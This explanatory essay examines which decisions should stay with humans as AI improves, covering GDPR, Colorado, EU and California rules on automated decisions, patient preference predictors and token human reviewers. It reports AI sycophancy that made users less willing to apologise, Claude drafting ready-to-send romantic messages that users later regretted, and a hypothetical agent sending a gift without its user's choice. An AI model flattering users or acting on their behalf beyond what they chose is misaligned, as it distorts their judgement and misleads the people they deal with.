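The EU's GDPR generally prohibits solely automated decisions, with narrower exceptions when they rely on data about health, sex life, sexual orientation, religion, political opinions and a few other subjects. A lender can't justify automating loan decisions as necessary for its contracts if the software relies on health data. It needs suitable safeguards and either the applicant's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Moods and private messages aren't on the list of protected subjects, though they often reveal things that are. The rule doesn't reserve decisions based on sensitive data for a person, since explicit consent can still permit full automation.

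Whether information is intimate doesn't settle whether a human should decide. A music app that guesses Leila is sad and plays gentler songs uses intimate information, but having an employee pick the songs would only reveal her mood to a stranger. If the app sold its guess to her insurer, she would have a serious complaint even if a human underwriter set her premium. Alexander's score contained nothing intimate, but he badly needed a person to decide.

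A person can help interpret intimate information because its meaning is often unclear. A threat can be a joke, a diary entry or a plan. But a reviewer who only reads the transcript has the same evidence as the software, unlike the Allegheny call screeners, who had heard the caller. The sister Leila chose as her contact is best placed to find out what Leila meant, because she can call her and ask.

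## Which choices lose their value when someone else makes them?

Some decisions seem to get part of their value from the person who makes them, so they lose that part when someone else makes them, even if the result improves. Similarly, a call from Leila's sister would mean something to Leila that the same words from a stranger would not.

In *Computers in control* (1999), the philosopher Arthur Kuflik wrote that it would seem wrong to let a computer choose a present for a friend or solve the daily crossword, even though it might do both more reliably. He concluded that there is some limit to how much of a person's life anyone or anything else can appropriately live for them. But he thought people could reasonably defer to expertise, human or computerised, provided they check from time to time that it still works as they authorised and stay ready to withdraw that authority.

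The objection to delegating these choices applies to people as much as to machines. Susienka wants a moral agent to bear the weight of a grave decision, and any competent judge could do that. But if Nadia owes her friend Ben a birthday present and has her assistant choose it, it doesn't help that the assistant is human.

Suppose Nadia's AI agent reads in her messages that Ben has broken his teapot, and sends him a new one with a card. Nadia would have bought him a dull book, so Ben gets a better present, but he believes that she noticed the broken teapot. He will probably value the present less if he learns the truth, and he will remain mistaken about his friend if he doesn't. If the agent had only told Nadia about the teapot and let her choose the present, it would have kept most of its value, though perhaps not all, since she still hadn't noticed the broken teapot herself.

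### The result and the chooser

We can find out where the value of a choice lies by imagining that someone else reached the same result and asking what would be missing. If software picks the antibiotic that a doctor would have picked, the patient recovers just the same. If software decides that Nadia owes Ben an apology, then writes and sends one, Ben gets a message, but Nadia hasn't admitted anything and may not even know it was sent.

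Most personal decisions contain some choices of each kind.

| Decision | Software could settle | The person has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| A present | Where to buy it, when to send it | What this friend would like |
| An apology | How much to repay for any damage | Whether they were wrong and are sorry |
| Marriage | Whom to meet | Whether to marry this person |
| Having children | What the medical risks are | Whether to become a parent |
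| Care for a parent | Which nursing home is safest | How much of their own time to give |

The last row is the hardest to divide. If software finds a better nursing home than a son would have found, his mother is better off and has lost nothing. The software can also remind him to visit. But if it writes his weekly messages to her, she is no longer hearing from him, even if the messages are kinder than his own.

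Evidence is mixed on whether a personal message loses its value when AI helps word it. The University of Kent's *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds* reports that using AI for personal communication saved time but could harm the sender's reputation. However, in the interviews reported in *From Content to Strategy* (2026), only a few participants thought it insincere of others to use AI this way, and most saw it as a sign of effort. One participant nearly cried when she found out that her mother had asked an AI system how to talk to her. All the participants used AI for such advice themselves, so they may have been unusually forgiving.

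The two findings are compatible if people care about effort and intention more than authorship. The mother had already decided to get closer to her daughter, and the software helped her do it. *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (2026), a study of AI-written romantic messages, found that people mostly described the software as a translator of feelings they already had. Some used it to work out what they felt, which is a bigger step because someone who asks a chatbot whether they still love their partner may reach an answer they would not have reached themselves.

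### Hard choices

The philosopher Ruth Chang's argument in *Human in the Loop!* covers larger choices, about careers, marriage and children. She defines a hard choice as one between options that a person can compare, although neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such options "on a par". Typically each is better in some respects, as with living in the city or the country.

Two options can be unequal even when neither is better. Suppose a graduate thinks that neither law nor graphic design would be the better career for her. If the two were exactly equal, an extra £500 a year from the law firm would make law the better choice. For most people it wouldn't, so the careers were not equal.

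Chang accepts tossing a coin between equal options. She also allows an arbitrary pick when the options are uncertain or impossible to compare, or when the concept that should decide between them is vague. But she thinks the relation between the options in a hard choice never justifies a coin toss, so something else has to settle the choice.

Ruth Chang's answer is commitment, which she holds a machine can't make on a person's behalf. In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), she explains that by committing to philosophy, a person gives herself more reason to be a philosopher than a lawyer, even after the reasons she started with have run out. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* gives a romantic example. Someone who commits to Harry makes him the best person for her to spend her life with, but if she merely drifts into living with him, she has still chosen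 him and he remains on a par with Tom or Dick.

A sceptic can reply that such choices are hard only because people know too little, so a good enough forecast of both careers would settle the graduate's question and leave her no special part in the decision. Chang's earlier paper *Hard Choices* (2017) rejects this explanation, along with the idea that the options can't be compared at all. The dispute is difficult to settle by argument, but how satisfied the graduate would be as a lawyer depends partly on how wholeheartedly she takes up the law. Any forecast of her satisfaction therefore depends on an assumption about her commitment, which is what the forecast is supposed to guide.

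Chang does not conclude from this that AI should be confined to being a "mere aid". She doubts that any government could enforce such a limit worldwide, and points out that algorithms already choose people's news and decide whether they qualify for mortgages. She would rather make it safer for machines to choose for people by building them to recognise hard choices. Current systems can only rank one option as better than, worse than or equal to another, according to The Dartmouth's *Oxford professor Ruth Chang discusses AI and human values* (2024). A system that scores law at 0.51 and design at 0.49 will recommend law, though the gap may mean nothing. Chang wants to add a fourth verdict that would make the system pass the decision to a person.

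Such a system would have to distinguish options that are on a par from options it lacks information about, because in the second case it should look for more information. It would also need a way to determine which person should decide. When a careers app hands the choice back to the graduate, she will live with what she commits to. If a bank's software rates two loan applicants as on a par and refers them to an employee, the employee makes the commitment and the applicants bear the result. Chang's account explains why a person has to settle a hard choice, but not which person, and for careers and marriages who decides is what matters most.

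### Predicting what a patient would want

Other people sometimes have to make a deeply personal medical choice for a patient who can't make it. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, begin with the case of S, a married 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped. Doctors revived her, but the lack of oxygen had severely damaged her brain. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. She left no written instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would have wanted doctors to continue treatment.

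In many countries, relatives who decide for a patient are supposed to apply "substituted judgment", which means choosing what the patient would choose if she could. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (Howard, Rivlin and colleagues, 2022) reports that relatives correctly predict whether a patient would accept a treatment 54% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Discussing the patient's wishes beforehand doesn't seem to help. The task also harms the relatives. In one study, a third of those who decided for a relative in intensive care developed symptoms of post-traumatic stress, as did nearly 82% of those who made end-of-life decisions.

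Researchers first proposed software that would predict a patient's wishes from surveys of similar people. Earp and colleagues propose training a language model on the patient's own emails, medical records and answers to questionnaires. The two methods could make different predictions for S. Surveys might suggest that most young women like her would refuse artificial feeding, while her own writing might suggest that she would want it.

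Nobody has yet tested the full system. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) cites another team's prototype, which used a different kind of machine learning and was right up to 70.6% of the time. That would mean about 3 to 17 more correct predictions per hundred patients than relatives make, though the comparison is rough because the numbers come from different studies. In all such tests, researchers ask healthy people about imaginary illnesses and check predictions against their answers. People who are actually ill may choose differently, and S can never confirm what she would have wanted.

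If the software proves clearly better, there is a good argument for letting it replace the relatives. Substituted judgment aims to respect the patient's choice, and relatives decide mainly because people assume they know her wishes. Earp and colleagues cite Hubbard and Greenblum, who conclude that a more accurate and less biased predictor should take over. Patients seem to lean the same way, since only 21.8% still put family involvement first after learning that relatives often don't know what patients want.

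If S's husband remembered her saying last month that she would never want artificial feeding, doctors would take that into account even if he had no idea why. Critics who object that software can't appreciate the reasons behind a patient's wishes are therefore holding it to a standard that relatives don't have to meet.

Relatives see their role differently. Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had made such decisions, and 21 supported using a predictor if it improved accuracy. But the overwhelming majority thought the relative should decide whether and how to use it, because the relative bears the responsibility. Some feared that hospitals would otherwise use the software to refuse expensive care. A few said they had decided based on what was best for the patient, so an accurate prediction of her wishes would not have changed their minds.

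That last group has noticed that accuracy isn't all that matters. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into two questions: what the patient would have chosen, and whether that choice should settle the matter. Software might answer the first better than a husband can, but the second is a moral question that a better prediction doesn't answer.

The choice about S's treatment belongs to S, but that gives her relatives only limited support. When her husband or parents decide, someone else is already making the choice for her. Their strongest claim is that she may have wanted them to decide. Someone might rather have her husband decide, knowing he could get it wrong, than have a program search her emails and get it right. If S said so, her husband should keep the decision even if the software is more accurate. If she asked for the software instead, his discomfort is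 a poor reason to ignore her. A doctor could ask which she prefers at a routine appointment, years before the decision arises.

S, like most patients, left no instructions of either kind, so her relatives should decide, with the prediction as evidence. Howard and colleagues suggest making the prediction a "soft default" that doctors follow unless the relative objects. This would spare an uncertain relative some anguish, but a default is hard to resist. Critics of the software already worry that a numerical answer will put the burden of proof on the family. Showing relatives the evidence behind the prediction would be safer. Earp and colleagues give the example of a 1990 email in which a man, writing about a friend's father after a stroke, said he would never want to live like that. Relatives can read such an email and judge whether he meant it, which they can't do with only a figure like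 "71% likely to refuse."

The software may also find no clear answer. If S loved life but dreaded dependence, the two options may have been on a par for her, and she would have settled the matter only by deciding. In that case there is no hidden preference to predict. If the figure is near 50%, the family should understand that they have to make this choice themselves and that they haven't failed to discover hers.

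### What people hand over already

Unlike S, most people who let AI make personal choices could make them themselves. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study led from Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. AI models rated each conversation, so that no person had to read it, for three kinds of risk:

- the user might come to believe something false (reality distortion)
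- the user might let the AI make moral judgements for them (value judgment distortion)
- the user might hand over actions that express their values (action distortion)

Severe cases of each kind appeared in fewer than 0.1% of conversations. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076%. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

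The most relevant cases involve romantic messages. In some conversations, Claude wrote ready-to-send texts over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, choosing the emojis and telling users how many hours to wait before replying. Users sent the texts almost unchanged and came back for the next one. Some later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

These rates measure the potential for harm, since the researchers usually couldn't see what users did next. About 270 conversations in the sample, or 0.018%, showed signs that someone had acted against their own values. The true number is probably higher because people who regret a message may never return to tell the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues consider deference harmful only when it leaves a person with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions that don't fit their own values. By that standard, a man who hates writing and is happy with the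 message Claude drafted has lost nothing, though the woman who receives it may feel that something was lost.

Users can't be relied on to notice the problem at the time. They gave the riskier conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

AI can also change a personal choice without making it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter users and agree with them too readily. Eleven leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided 51% of the time with Reddit users who had asked strangers on a forum to judge their behaviour and been judged in the wrong.

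Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. Those whose behaviour was endorsed rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger when participants only imagined the conflict. In letters to the other person, 50% of those who had been endorsed apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

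The experiments had no neutral group, so part of the gap may come from criticism making people more apologetic. They also measured intentions after a single exchange, with models older than those people use now. Still, the participants wrote their own letters and had the final say on whether to apologise, and a few minutes of agreement changed how many did.

### Friends, matchmakers and wanting relief

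People have always had help with such choices. Parents and matchmakers arrange marriages, and friends rewrite each other's messages. In Edmond Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, Cyrano writes love letters for the handsome Christian, and Roxane falls in love with the man she imagines from the letters. If that help was acceptable, it is hard to see why help from software should be worse.

Handing a choice to a machine is often no worse than handing it to another person. Under Kuflik's standard, a friend couldn't choose Nadia's present for her, but a friend or a chatbot could suggest ideas. A matchmaker who proposes a husband leaves the decision to marry to the couple. Roxane gave her love to the wrong man because she didn't know who was writing, and no machine was involved.

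Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the flattering reply and others that an AI had, and it was equally persuasive either way. So a flattering friend can do as much damage as an AI in one conversation. But the models flattered people more often than other people did, and a friend will usually tire well before the fiftieth message. A friend may also know Ben and take his side.

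Another objection is that some people want someone else to choose. Danaher thinks it can be good to let machines take responsibility for tragic choices, and the figures on relatives of intensive care patients make that easy to understand. An adult who finds her own choices exhausting may reasonably hand over many of them, including the crossword. But she can give up only what is hers, and if she lets software decide whether to apologise to Ben, he also loses something without having agreed to it. S's husband could ask to be relieved of the decision, but he could not give up S's claim to have someone take her wishes seriously.

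### A better guide for designers than for courts

No sensible legislature would require Nadia to choose her own presents. Officials enforcing such a law would have to read private messages to find out who wrote them. Families and cultures also disagree about which choices belong to one person, and a couple who welcome their parents' advice on whom to marry might find a stricter rule insulting.

The law usually protects these choices by stopping other people from taking them away. A marriage, for example, generally requires the consent of both spouses, whoever introduced them, but courts do not ask whether either spouse consulted a chatbot before consenting. People therefore remain free to let another person or an AI choose for them, which seems right when they know they are doing it.

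Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to make models less flattering because users prefer them that way, and suggest that regulators could require tests for sycophancy before release. Developers could also stop treating a thumbs-up as proof that relationship advice was good. The flattering replies in the experiments were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so an assistant could raise it whenever someone describes a quarrel.

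An assistant's design matters most at the point where helping users turns into deciding for them. An assistant asked to write an apology could first ask what the user thinks they did wrong. Asking the user to approve a finished draft is a weaker protection for their choice. In the cancellation-letter experiment, most people sent a letter they hadn't asked for.

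## Is the line between assistance and authority too vague to apply?

An AI assistant can suggest one word of an apology, a sentence or the whole thing, and nobody can identify the word at which the apology stops being the user's own. Lawmakers have the same difficulty saying where assistance becomes authority in hiring, lending and benefits decisions, and critics conclude that the line is too vague to apply.

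The charge of vagueness combines four objections. Some cases are borderline, and no definition settles them. Every AI output influences something, so a law about influence might have to cover spell-checkers. The criteria of permanence, rights, intimacy and relationships overlap, and together they might cover every decision. Finally, a company can evade the law by renaming its system, or by adding a reviewer who approves everything, without changing how it decides. Evasion is the most serious problem because it would remain even if the law were precise.

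### Borderline cases

Suppose a recruiter spends ten minutes reading each application before she accepts or rejects the software's recommendation. She has clearly reviewed the application, and she still would have if she had spent one second less. But if one second never makes a difference, then after 600 such cuts she spends no time on the application and still counts as reviewing it. This is a version of the sorites paradox, which ancient Greek philosophers posed about a heap of sand that loses one grain at a time.

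Taking one second off a review must sometimes matter, because otherwise a review could be cut to no time at all and still count as one. Philosophers disagree about how to explain this. Timothy Williamson argues that there is an exact point at which the review stops being one, although nobody can know where it is. Kit Fine argues that a vague word has several acceptable boundaries, and that a statement using it is true if it holds for all of them. Others think that something can be a review to a greater or lesser degree. On any of these theories, ten minutes of reading is a review, while zero seconds and Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim are clearly not.

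The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a similar point in 1958 about a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, and disagreement about whether it covers roller skates is no reason to doubt that.

This answer shows that there are clear cases, but not that they are common. If most AI tools were borderline cases, a law could be meaningful and still leave employers and applicants unsure whether it applied.

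### Precise rules and flexible standards

Lawmakers can reduce the guessing by writing a precise rule, such as a speed limit of 70 miles an hour, instead of a standard, such as a duty to drive carefully. The law professor Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that the choice depends largely on whether legislators fill in the details in advance or drivers, police and courts do it case by case. A rule is therefore more worthwhile when the same situation comes up often.

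Automated decisions are frequent, which favours rules, but they also vary a lot and the technology changes quickly, which favours standards. A rule that a reviewer must spend at least three minutes on each file would be easy to check, but she could evade it by leaving the file open without reading it. A standard that she must consider the evidence would be harder to evade but also harder to enforce.

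Lawmakers can combine the two with a presumption. A regulator might presume that a review of less than 30 seconds doesn't count unless the company proves otherwise. The cutoff is arbitrary, but a company with a good explanation for a quick review can still give it.

### Colorado and "material influence"

The objection that all assistance influences decisions has some merit. Spell-checking a job application, for example, may affect whether the applicant gets an interview. If any effect on the outcome made software a decision-maker, most office software would be one.

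Colorado's legislators have tried twice to exclude trivial influence. Their 2024 law covered AI systems that were a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision, a term defined to include output that assists the decision and could alter its outcome. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by these systems, and required companies using them to assess their impact. The legislators postponed this law, then replaced it in May 2026 with *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

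The new duties are lighter and no longer include a general duty of care or impact assessments. A company must tell people that it uses the technology and keep records for three years. If a decision goes against someone, the company must explain the technology's role within 30 days and, on request, let them correct wrong data and have a human reconsider the decision.

Under the new definition, software "materially influences" a decision if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying". The law exempts spell-checkers, calculators and databases, as well as spreadsheets that need human analysis and don't use machine learning. It also doesn't cover software used only to summarise or organise information for human review, unless the software produces a score, ranking or other inference that materially influences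 the result.

The law is easier to enforce because it names ranking and scoring. A regulator can see that software ranks people, but not what a recruiter would have done without it. The text still leaves unclear whether a ranking is enough by itself or whether the regulator must also show that it changed the outcome. The state's attorney general may settle this through rules with presumptions, examples and "objective indicators".

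The exemption for summaries is harder to defend. It assumes that software can shorten a document without judging what matters, and the Home Office's asylum summaries are a reason to doubt that. If a summary left out an applicant's main qualification, she would have to make the awkward argument that the omission was an inference by the software.

### What the EU exempts

The EU's AI Act lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and decisions on benefits, and classifies AI intended for them as high-risk. The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it and show that it meets the Act's requirements. The organisation that uses the system must assign competent people to oversee it.

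Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it does not materially influence the outcome because it is intended to do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as spotting duplicate documents
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed, such as a drafted text
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
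- prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing files

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate them, for instance by predicting how well they will do their jobs.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret these exemptions narrowly. Software can be exempt if it sorts visa papers into fixed folders, such as identity documents and travel plans, but not if it labels them "useful" or "less useful". Showing a benefits officer the relevant law may count as preparatory work, but recommending an outcome for a particular claimant does not.

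The Commission also says that a maker cannot escape the high-risk category simply by having a person make the final decision, because human involvement doesn't change what a system is for. It can only help to show that the system's own task is procedural or preparatory. High-risk systems must have human oversight, so it would be odd if having it made a system low-risk.

These guidelines are still a draft. *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an article from the legal publisher Legal 500, reports that the consultation closed in July and that the Commission had not adopted a final version by 20 November 2026. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

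However, the EU has adopted the revised dates. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the Act partly because technical standards and national authorities were late. The rules for listed uses such as recruitment now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, according to the updated timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from August 2028. The amendments to Article 6, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), concern safety components in products and do not change the four exemptions.

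### California and "substantial replacement"

The California Privacy Protection Agency chose a narrower test in regulations it completed in 2025. They cover technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially replaces" it, meaning a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. Companies that use such technology for significant decisions, including hiring, must comply by 1 January 2027.

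To count as human involvement, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Someone who only clicks "approve" doesn't qualify. If the person does qualify, these rules do not apply to the technology, however strongly it influences them.

An earlier draft would also have covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, but the agency removed that language after businesses objected. The employment discrimination rules of California's civil rights regulator, however, cover automated systems that either make a decision or facilitate a human one. A hiring tool can therefore be outside the privacy rules and still expose the employer to a discrimination claim.

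### One hiring tool under three laws

Suppose a company receives 400 applications for a job, and its recruiter, Erin, must choose eight people to interview. The company is large enough for all three laws to apply, and it could buy any of four versions of an AI tool. The first summarises each CV, and the second flags gaps in employment. With either, Erin opens all 400 applications. The third ranks the candidates, and she reads the top 40. The fourth automatically rejects the bottom half.

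| Version | EU AI Act, on the draft guidelines | Colorado | California privacy rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises CVs | Probably exempt if it only restates facts | Not covered | Not covered |
| Flags employment gaps | Probably high-risk | Depends on how Erin uses the flags | Not covered |
| Ranks candidates | High-risk | Covered | Probably covered for the 360 she never opens |
| Rejects the bottom half | High-risk | Covered | Covered |

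The Commission's draft exempts a tool that recognises and organises the information in CVs so that recruiters can search it, and the summaries are close to that example. But the draft treats a tool as high-risk if it produces competence profiles that affect the shortlist. A summary that lists an applicant's last three jobs is probably exempt, but one that describes her as a "proven leader" probably isn't. In California, the answer depends on whether Erin still opens the CVs. If she decided from the summaries alone, she would no longer be considering the other relevant information, and the company might lose its argument that a person was involved.

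Flags are the hardest case. A two-year employment gap may mean that someone was ill, in prison or caring for a child, so a tool that flags gaps can easily count against carers. The draft guidelines describe a background-checking tool that draws on records such as credit data and whose alerts include unexplained employment gaps. They classify it as high-risk because it profiles applicants and heavily influences who advances. A company whose software only subtracts dates could argue that it performs a narrow procedural task, like software that spots incomplete forms, but this argument is weak if the flag is meant to raise doubts about the applicant.

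Under Colorado's definition, the same flag can be covered or not depending on how Erin uses it. If she marks people down for a gap, the flag affects the outcome. If she only asks about the gap at the interview, the company can call the use incidental. The company could also avoid the law by calculating the gaps with an ordinary spreadsheet formula, but an applicant she marked down would be no better off.

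The ranking shows most clearly that the laws apply different tests. The Commission's draft classifies an almost identical tool, which produces lists such as the "top 5 candidates", as high-risk even though recruiters can override it. Ranking is also on Colorado's list. In California, Erin is involved in the decisions about the 40 people whose applications she reads, but it is hard to see how she analysed the other 360 applications without opening them. The company might reply that she could have opened them and chose to stop at 40. If she read all 400 and used the ranking only as a guide, California's privacy rules would no longer cover the tool, but Colorado and EU law still would.

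Someone advising this company could answer eight of the twelve questions in the table with some confidence. The laws disagree mostly because they apply different tests, not because their wording is vague. The EU's test is what the maker intended the tool to do, which makes sense for a law that applies before any recruiter has used the tool. Colorado's test is how the output affects the decision, and California's is what the person does. A regulator who wants companies to read every application has a reason to choose California's test, because companies that read them all fall outside the rules.

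But California's test doesn't cover influence on people who are paying attention. Participants in the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues saw every candidate and still followed the AI's racial preferences. A recruiter who did the same could easily meet California's definition of human involvement, but the company would still have duties to the applicants under the EU and Colorado tests.

The consequences of crossing the line also differ by place. None of the three laws reserves hiring for people. Colorado mainly gives rejected applicants information and a chance to be reconsidered, and California gives notice, access to information and, with some exceptions for hiring, a right to opt out. In the EU, the GDPR's separate limits on solely automated decisions would also apply to the last version of the tool. Misclassifying a borderline tool may therefore lead to an unnecessary notice,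 which does much less harm than wrongly banning the tool.

### Do the criteria cover everything?

If read loosely, three of the four criteria apply even to a trivial decision, such as a public library suspending a borrower's card over a late book. The borrower may object, her borrowing record may reveal an illness, and nobody can give her back the week she couldn't borrow.

A librarian doesn't have to decide whether to suspend a library card, because the criteria only matter for consequential decisions. A suspension rarely has a serious effect on anyone's life, so software can handle it. "Serious" is vague too, but it clearly applies to losing a home and not to losing a library card for a week.

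Serious decisions normally meet several criteria at once, and this overlap does no harm. A robbery can also be an assault, and nobody concludes that the two crimes are the same. When an insurer refuses a life-saving treatment, the permanence of the harm and the patient's rights are both reasons to have a person examine the refusal. But her records are intimate, which is a reason to let as few people as possible read them, and so a reason not to add more reviewers. Counting how many criteria a decision meets would hide this conflict.

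Lawmakers have mostly avoided the problem by writing closed lists. Colorado's law covers seven domains: education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential government services. It excludes routine matters such as scheduling and customer service triage. The EU's list has eight broad areas but covers only the specific uses named within them.

Closed lists tend to miss cases. Colorado's employment category covers only work that creates, or may create, an employer-employee relationship, and the law exempts technology used for fraud prevention. For both reasons, the law might not cover automated suspensions like those at Uber, where software flagged self-employed drivers for suspected fraud. The EU's list includes self-employed work, and the European Commission's draft treats long or frequent suspensions from a platform as potentially equivalent to dismissal. Drivers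 suspended in the same way in Denver and Dublin could therefore have quite different protection.

### New labels and token reviewers

A company that wants to avoid these duties might describe its screening software as a general assistant and forbid its use in hiring in the terms of service. Under the European Commission's draft, a maker's intentions include what it tells customers in instructions, advertising and technical documents, so a disclaimer doesn't work if the sales material promotes the forbidden use. If the maker presents a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended.

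An employer that uses a general AI tool to build an agent for sifting CVs can also take on the maker's duties, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026). In Colorado, a chatbot is exempt only if its usage policy forbids consequential decisions and nobody markets, configures or intends it for them. An employer that configures a chatbot to screen applicants would therefore seem to lose the exemption, even if the policy forbids that use.

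These rules make relabelling harder, but they depend on someone noticing it. Makers in the EU assess for themselves whether Article 6(3) exempts them. They must document the assessment and register the system, and national authorities can overrule and fine them, but no authority checks each claim in advance. The new dates also leave a gap because, according to Legal 500, systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company could therefore avoid the rules by launching its hiring tool in November 2027 and not changing the design significantly. Public authorities must bring their systems into line by August 2030 anyway, but private employers have no such deadline.

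A token reviewer is useful to a company only where the law rewards having one. In the EU, having one doesn't affect whether the tool is high-risk. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) warns employers that a person's formal final decision won't necessarily keep a tool out of that category. In California, a qualifying reviewer takes the technology outside the privacy rules, so a company has a strong reason to claim that its reviewer qualifies.

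Colorado's definition of meaningful human review is more useful to copy than California's. Under Colorado's, the reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, consider the available relevant primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the output, and not "default to the system output". That last condition addresses automation bias directly, whereas California's definition mostly concerns what the reviewer knows and looks at.

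Colorado requires this review only if the person asks for it after an adverse outcome, and only "to the extent commercially reasonable". An employer with 392 rejected applicants may say that reconsidering them all is not commercially reasonable. Applicants cannot sue, since only the attorney general can enforce the law, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. The Colorado General Assembly set aside $46,190 for the work in the 2026–27 budget year, assuming it would need two-fifths of one extra full-time employee. The definition may be clear enough, but an employer that ignores it runs little risk of discovery.

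### Lists of reserved decisions

Some lawmakers have listed decisions that software may not make, as California did with refusals of medical care. A list removes much of the uncertainty about which decisions need a person. An insurer doesn't have to work out whether a refusal is important enough to need one, and a patient can check the statute.

But a list doesn't settle whether a person made the decision, and companies can argue about what counts as a decision. If a law allowed only people to reject job applicants, Erin's company could say that it never rejected the 360 people at the bottom of the ranking and just didn't invite them. A list therefore has to describe effects as well as formal acts. The Commission's draft does this for workers who already have a job. It counts an employer's omissions as decisions if they materially affect the worker, and it also covers cases where a manager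 formally decides but relies significantly on the AI's output.

Lists also go out of date. The EU plans to review its list every year, and the Commission can add uses without a new act of parliament. This is sensible, but it leaves people unprotected until someone notices and describes a new use.

### Tests of the reviewer

If a company claims that a person reviews the software's output, a regulator can require it to test that person with planted errors. Suppose Erin's company says she reads all 400 applications and isn't bound by the ranking. The company could add 20 clearly qualified, invented applicants, make the tool rank them near the bottom, and ask her to mark everyone who deserves a closer look. The regulator might set the pass mark at eight of the 20.

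A reviewer who finds 60% of such applicants would pass about 98% of the time, while one who finds 10% would pass less than once in 2,000 attempts. A reviewer who finds 40% would pass a little more than half the time, so the test is unreliable for people near the boundary. But it separates good reviewers from token ones, and would do so almost as well with a pass mark of seven or nine, so the regulator can choose the exact number arbitrarily without treating the clear cases arbitrarily.

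The test works best for companies that make many similar decisions. A business that hires one person a year couldn't run it, so a regulator would have to rely on records of what the recruiter opened, which are weaker evidence.

### Judging linked systems as a whole

A company can also divide a decision among several tools that each look harmless. One module could extract skills from CVs, another could count how many match the job description, and a third could offer interview slots to the candidates with the most matches first, until all eight are taken. The Commission's draft exempts software that only schedules interviews, and software that extracts information can be exempt too, but together these modules choose the eight interviewees without Erin.

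The draft deals with this by treating the combination as one system if the joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. Each module then loses any exemption it would have had by itself, and the same rule applies to AI agents that work through linked actions. A procedural tool keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and doesn't materially influence the case.

The boundary of this remedy is also vague, because a hiring process has no obvious beginning or end. A social network decides who sees the job advertisement, and applicants use AI to rewrite their CVs. The draft includes targeted job advertisements and leaves out tools that applicants control. This division is reasonable, but another drafter might make it differently. Responsibility is also harder to assign when separate firms run different parts of a process, as with SCHUFA and the lender that relied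 on its score.

A regulator can still test a linked system without settling every question about its boundaries. It can have the company run the same 400 applications through the process with one module switched off, or with that module's output shuffled at random, and compare the shortlists. If switching off the scheduler's ordering changes six of the eight shortlisted names, the ordering was selecting candidates, even if the company calls it something else.

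## Should the set of human decisions shrink as AI improves?

A regulator can test how well a hiring tool works this year. Next year's version may be better, and lawmakers who have reserved some decisions for people will then have to choose whether to keep doing so.

People could keep a fixed list of decisions for themselves, however accurate AI becomes. Moor's rule that computers should never choose our basic goals is such a list, with one entry. They could instead shorten the list as AI systems prove competent at each decision. Or they could let AI decide individual cases while they set the goals and remain able to take back the power to decide.

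If the list of human decisions is fixed, a doctor signs every prescription, even after software prescribes better than doctors do. If the list shrinks as AI improves, software might take over prescribing acne creams this year and blood thinners in ten years. Under revocable delegation, software prescribes everything, but legislators decide what the health service is for and can switch the software off.

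Whether a decision should stay with humans as AI improves depends on why people reserved it. If doctors must sign prescriptions because software makes mistakes, the rule should lapse once the software makes fewer mistakes than they do. But more accurate software is no reason to replace jurors if the power to convict is reserved for them because citizens should judge one another as equals.

### The dispute of November 2026

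Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* describes an Axios report of 25 November 2026 that relied on unnamed sources. Axios reported that some Anthropic employees associated with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had reached a consensus that people will hand authority to superintelligent AI and should do so safely instead of fighting to keep control. Anthropic disputed this account. A spokesperson said that Amodei had consistently championed human supervision and that the company trains Claude to preserve human control.

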